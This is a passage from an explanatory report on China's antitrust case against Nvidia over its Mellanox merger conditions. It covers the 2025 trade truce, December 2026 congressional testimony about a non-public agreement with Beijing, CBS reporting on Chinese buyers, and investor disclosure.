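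The timing of SAMR's other actions fits this explanation. It opened the Nvidia investigation a week after new US export controls, the Google investigation during a tariff fight, and the Qualcomm investigation before a leaders' meeting. Still, China and the United States were in dispute or in talks for most of this period, so almost any announcement about an American technology company would have come close to some trade event. SAMR announced the preliminary finding on the second morning of a two-day meeting, which is harder to explain as coincidence, especially if it had been holding the finding for weeks.

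Chinese state media and the experts they quote describe the case as normal enforcement. When SAMR opened it in December 2024, experts including Deng Feng, a law professor at Peking University, told China Daily that companies could not use geopolitical tensions as an excuse to break legal commitments. After the finding, Li likewise called China's actions "rule-based" and said they were not aimed at companies from any particular country. But Li also presented the antitrust and anti-dumping cases together as proof of China's resolve to protect its "core and lawful development interests" and urged Washington to stop its export controls, which suggests that the regulator was not concerned only with Nvidia's 2020 promises.

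Wu and Leng's own report contains better support for the enforcement view. Their sources said SAMR had spent months interviewing the parties and collecting legal opinions, as a regulator would if it intended to reach a decision it could defend. The supply condition also conflicts with US export controls, which SAMR could have identified without the Madrid talks.

These explanations are compatible. SAMR could have found what it sincerely considered a breach, and the government could then have chosen the most useful day to announce it. A strong case would also give China more leverage than a weak one, because Washington would have more reason to fear a fine. The evidence about timing is fairly good, but it concerns the decision to announce the finding and is almost no help in judging whether Nvidia broke the conditions. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because SAMR has not published its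 reasoning.

It is unclear whether SAMR would have pursued Nvidia if relations with Washington had been good. A detailed decision, with evidence of harm to particular customers, would support the view that SAMR was enforcing antitrust law. If China dropped the case in return for US concessions, that would suggest it was using the case as leverage. Less than two months after the preliminary finding, the US government announced that China would end investigations of this kind.

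## From the November 2025 trade truce to the testimony of December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to ease their countries' trade dispute. Two days later the White House published its account of each side's promises in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). According to the fact sheet, China would "terminate its various investigations" of American companies that make chips or supply chipmakers, including antitrust and anti-dumping cases.

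The White House did not name any company, but SAMR's investigations of Nvidia and Qualcomm fit the description, as does the commerce ministry's case on analog chips. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 4 March 2025, but the Nvidia case dates from December 2024, so only the promise about investigations could cover it. That promise has no deadline, whereas China was to buy at least 12 million metric tons of soybeans in the last two months of 2025.

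The United States agreed to cut tariffs by ten percentage points and to suspend for one year a rule that extended some export restrictions to affiliates of companies already subject to them. The rule would have made Nvidia turn away more Chinese customers, so suspending it slightly eased the conflict between US law and the supply condition. The White House announced no change to the performance limits on accelerators, which had caused most of that conflict.

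Lowenkron (2025), covering the announcement for Bloomberg, cited the White House as the source for China's promise to end the investigations. Beijing doesn't appear to have confirmed publicly that the promise applied to Nvidia, and it had a reason not to. The White House listed the end of the investigations under China's promise to stop its "retaliation" against US chipmakers, whereas Chinese state media had always presented the Nvidia case as ordinary law enforcement. If SAMR had openly dropped the case as part of a trade deal, it would have seemed to accept that the case was retaliation.

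### The case in 2026

There is no public sign that SAMR has closed or suspended the investigation. SAMR had not announced its final findings as of 3 December 2026, thirteen months after the truce, according to *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

Nvidia still describes the case to investors as a risk. Game Industry Library (2026), summarizing the annual report of February 2026, lists possible financial penalties and business restrictions in China. In its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia repeated the preliminary finding and the warning about penalties, and did not mention in that passage that China had promised to end such cases. If SAMR had told Nvidia that the case was over, the company would have had good reason to tell its shareholders. But companies are slow to delete risk warnings, so the repetition is only weak evidence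 that SAMR is still actively working on the case.

The White House may have claimed more than China had agreed to. Beijing may also have kept the case open for later use, or let it lapse without announcing it, as it reportedly did with Google in September 2025. SAMR loses very little by leaving a case open, and it can still impose a fine later.

The facts behind the case changed in February 2026, when the US government began licensing small shipments of the H200, a much stronger accelerator than the H20, to particular Chinese customers. By late April Nvidia had earned nothing from these licenses and did not know whether China would let the chips in. The chips also have to pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China, which makes them subject to a 25% import tariff.

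Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had discouraged customers from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data center products, including those designed to comply with US rules. A Chinese agency had also endorsed efficiency standards for data center chips that could exclude Nvidia even if Washington relaxed its controls. The company concluded that it could not make a competitive data center product for China that both governments would approve.

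According to Nvidia, SAMR objects that the company offered Chinese customers degraded products. If Washington now licenses a better one and Chinese officials keep it out, any claim that Nvidia is still in breach is weaker, because the company would be willing to supply the better product. SAMR could still penalize Nvidia for what it sold between 2022 and 2025.

Nvidia has also been entitled since April 2026 to ask SAMR to lift the conditions, but there is no report that it has. It would have a good argument about competition, because SAMR was worried in 2020 about Nvidia's share of the Chinese accelerator market, which was at least 95%, and by 2026 US export controls had shut Nvidia out of most of that market. But Nvidia would be applying to the regulator that had provisionally found it in violation, and it may prefer to wait for the final decision.

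### What Teter told Congress

The non-public conditions came up in December 2026 because two House committees, the Select Committee on China and the Foreign Affairs Committee, were investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China despite US export controls. The committees' leaders questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath on 1 December and its general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. They released Huang's transcript on 4 December with the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), and Teter's on 7 December with the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

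Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee, issued a statement on the evening of Teter's interview, before the transcript was available (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He said Teter had revealed a "secret agreement" with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Moolenaar, Nvidia had promised not to "onshore critical technology", or move it into the United States, in order to get the Mellanox purchase approved. The Jerusalem Post noted that he did not specify which technology the agreement covered, where it had to stay or whether the promise was still in force. Nvidia declined to comment.

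In the transcript, Teter said under questioning that Chinese regulators had threatened to block the purchase and that Nvidia had agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States. That concession is redacted in the published documents. According to the Associated Press, he said the regulators did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" if that meant Chinese customers would lose access to it.

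Teter has been Nvidia's general counsel since 2017 and ran its legal department during the negotiations, so he is a good witness that Nvidia made the concession. His explanation is less certain because it concerns other people's motives, but it is plausible. It fits the published conditions on stockpiling and open-source software, which also gave Chinese users some protection against a US cutoff.

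The technology's location matters under US export law, which covers products shipped from the United States and American products wherever they are. The law also covers some products made abroad, depending on how much controlled American technology they contain or whether the manufacturer used American technology to make them. If Nvidia had moved Mellanox's design work to California, more of Mellanox's products would have come under these rules. The technology's location was why Caixin's expert had thought US restrictions on Mellanox unlikely in 2020, and Nvidia's concession would have helped to keep the research in Israel.

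The concession gives China less protection now than it seemed to in 2020. Since 2022 the United States has applied its controls on advanced computing chips to many chips made abroad, and it could do the same to network equipment from Israel.

### "Secret" and "non-public"

Huang was questioned on the same subject in public on 3 December, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that senators of both parties asked about chips smuggled into China. One of them, Republican Jim Banks, read out Moolenaar's sentence about the agreement. Huang replied, "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement," according to *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* (Shalev, 2026).

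Both descriptions are partly right. SAMR had said publicly that it was withholding two conditions, so anyone who followed the case could know they existed, but their contents stayed secret for more than six years. Moolenaar's reference to the Communist Party is less precise. The party controls the Chinese state, but Nvidia made its commitments to a government regulator as part of a merger review.

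Huang did not tell the senators what the agreement requires, but said it had been little burden because Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel anyway. Shalev reports that Huang put the number of people there at 2,500 at the time of the purchase and the number of Nvidia employees in Israel now at about 7,000. *Nvidia's Huang Acknowledges Nonpublic Agreement With China Over Mellanox Deal* (Kim, 2026) gives a similar account of his answer.

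The growth in Israel makes it believable that Nvidia had no plan to move the business. But a company can change its plans when its government asks or the economics change, whereas Nvidia would need SAMR's consent to get out of a binding merger condition.

It is also unclear what Nvidia has to keep out of the United States. Teter spoke of technology and Huang of engineers. China Money Network's *Nvidia’s China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026), which summarizes a CBS News investigation, reports that trade experts took the phrase about onshoring to mean production. These are different promises, since Nvidia could keep every engineer in Israel and still transfer the patents to its American parent, or have the equipment assembled in Texas from Israeli designs. Only the text of the condition would show which of these it forbids.

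On 3 December, Reuters could not determine whether the agreement was one of the two conditions SAMR had withheld, and Kim still called it unclear two days later. The committees later released Teter's transcript, and his testimony about a redacted concession makes it very likely that the agreement was one of them. But the concession he described may account for only one of the two conditions, in which case the other is still unknown.

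The agreement's critics worry more about Chinese influence over an American company than about Israel. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology at the US National Security Council, told CBS News that a deal giving Beijing "leverage over Nvidia" would be a national security problem. David Feith, another former National Security Council official, called it "perverse" for American companies to accept Beijing's demands quietly while loudly attacking US restrictions.

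However, with China accounting for $372 million, or 28%, of Mellanox's 2019 revenue, Nvidia's only options in 2020 were to negotiate with SAMR or give up the deal, as Qualcomm had done with NXP. McGuire's concern therefore applies to any American company that needs Chinese approval for a merger.

Teter's interview also showed how far U.S. and Chinese demands on Nvidia had diverged. When they released the transcript, Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, criticized the company for helping Alibaba and other Chinese customers negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips. To SAMR, that help would look like an effort to keep supplying the Chinese market, as Nvidia promised to do in 2020.

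### The CBS News report on Chinese buyers

On the day the transcript came out, Boswell, an investigative reporter, made a more serious accusation in CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026). Citing Chinese corporate and government filings, Boswell wrote that the 2020 agreement had helped state-controlled companies get around US export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips.

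The argument depends on the idea that fast networks can help compensate for slower chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections between the chips inside a server, to stay within the US limits at the time. Those limits did not apply to the Mellanox equipment that links one server to another. A Chinese company could therefore buy many H800s, connect them with Mellanox equipment and train large models on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, described such a system in a technical report.

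China Money Network sets out the evidence on three companies:

| Company | What the filings show |
|---|---|
| Hangjin Technology, controlled by the Wuhan local government | A non-binding five-year agreement, signed in 2024, to use the "latest generation" of Nvidia chips with Mellanox equipment |
| Greattown, majority-owned by a Chinese state fund | A cluster of about 1,000 H800 chips on an Nvidia/Mellanox network, disclosed in May 2024 |
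| Shanghai Century Litong Data Services | Servers with hundreds of H800 chips and Mellanox equipment, worth at least $18 million, ordered in September 2023 and delivered in November |

The filings show that Chinese companies, two of them state-controlled, used or planned to use Nvidia chips with Mellanox networks, but they do not show that anyone broke US law. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a license until the United States restricted it in October 2023. Greattown disclosed its cluster seven months later, but the filings do not establish when it got the chips. Century Litong received its servers just after the restriction took effect, which is more suspicious, but a supplier could have imported the chips earlier and installed them afterwards. Hangjin's agreement was non-binding, so it does not prove that the company received any chips.

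The link to the 2020 agreement is weaker still. The obligation to supply Chinese customers was one of the five conditions that SAMR published at the time, so it was never secret. Nvidia also wanted to sell in China for ordinary commercial reasons, and nothing in the filings suggests that it would have refused these customers without the condition. The secret concession concerned where Mellanox's technology would be kept. It could have helped these buyers only if Nvidia would otherwise have moved that technology to the United States and Washington had then restricted it.

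The evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that Nvidia kept within the rules while its network equipment undermined their purpose. Nvidia rejects this too, and has warned investors about "incorrect allegations" that its compliance satisfies the letter of the regulations but not their spirit. In the same filing, though, it acknowledged that the US government might control network interconnects to stop customers from building large clusters for training advanced models, so it accepts that the equipment can help customers build them.

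China Money Network reported that Nvidia, the Chinese government and the companies named in the filings did not respond to CBS News. Nvidia has said it always complied with export regulations.

### Disclosure to investors

Boswell also reported that Nvidia did not tell investors about the agreement until more than three years after making it, and that it still has not disclosed all the terms. US securities law requires a company to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important when it has a duty to disclose them or when omitting them would make its other statements misleading, so a company does not have to publish every commitment it makes.

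The supply condition was probably not important in that sense in 2020. Nvidia had promised to sell its products in a large market where it wanted to sell them anyway, and investors could read SAMR's published decision. The promise became a liability in August 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the A100 and H100. If Nvidia first told investors about the condition more than three years after April 2020, they went at least seven months without a warning from the company about the conflict. By then, according to China Money Network, Nvidia's filings described both a duty to keep supplying accelerators under its agreement with Beijing and a duty to follow "applicable U.S. export controls".

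Whether Nvidia should have disclosed the non-public concession is harder to judge. Investors might have wanted to know that a foreign regulator could limit where Nvidia put a multibillion-dollar business. But SAMR had classed the text as confidential, and publishing it might have angered the regulator. No US authority has publicly accused Nvidia of breaking disclosure rules over Mellanox.

### Pressure for tighter controls

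Moolenaar and Mast used the testimony to argue that Congress should pass new export control legislation before the end of 2026. On 7 December Vice President JD Vance also urged Congress to "get very serious about strengthening export controls", the Associated Press reported. If Congress restricts more accelerators, Nvidia will have even fewer to offer Chinese customers under the supply condition. A law that also covered network interconnects could stop Nvidia from selling Chinese customers the Mellanox products that earlier US rules had largely left unrestricted.
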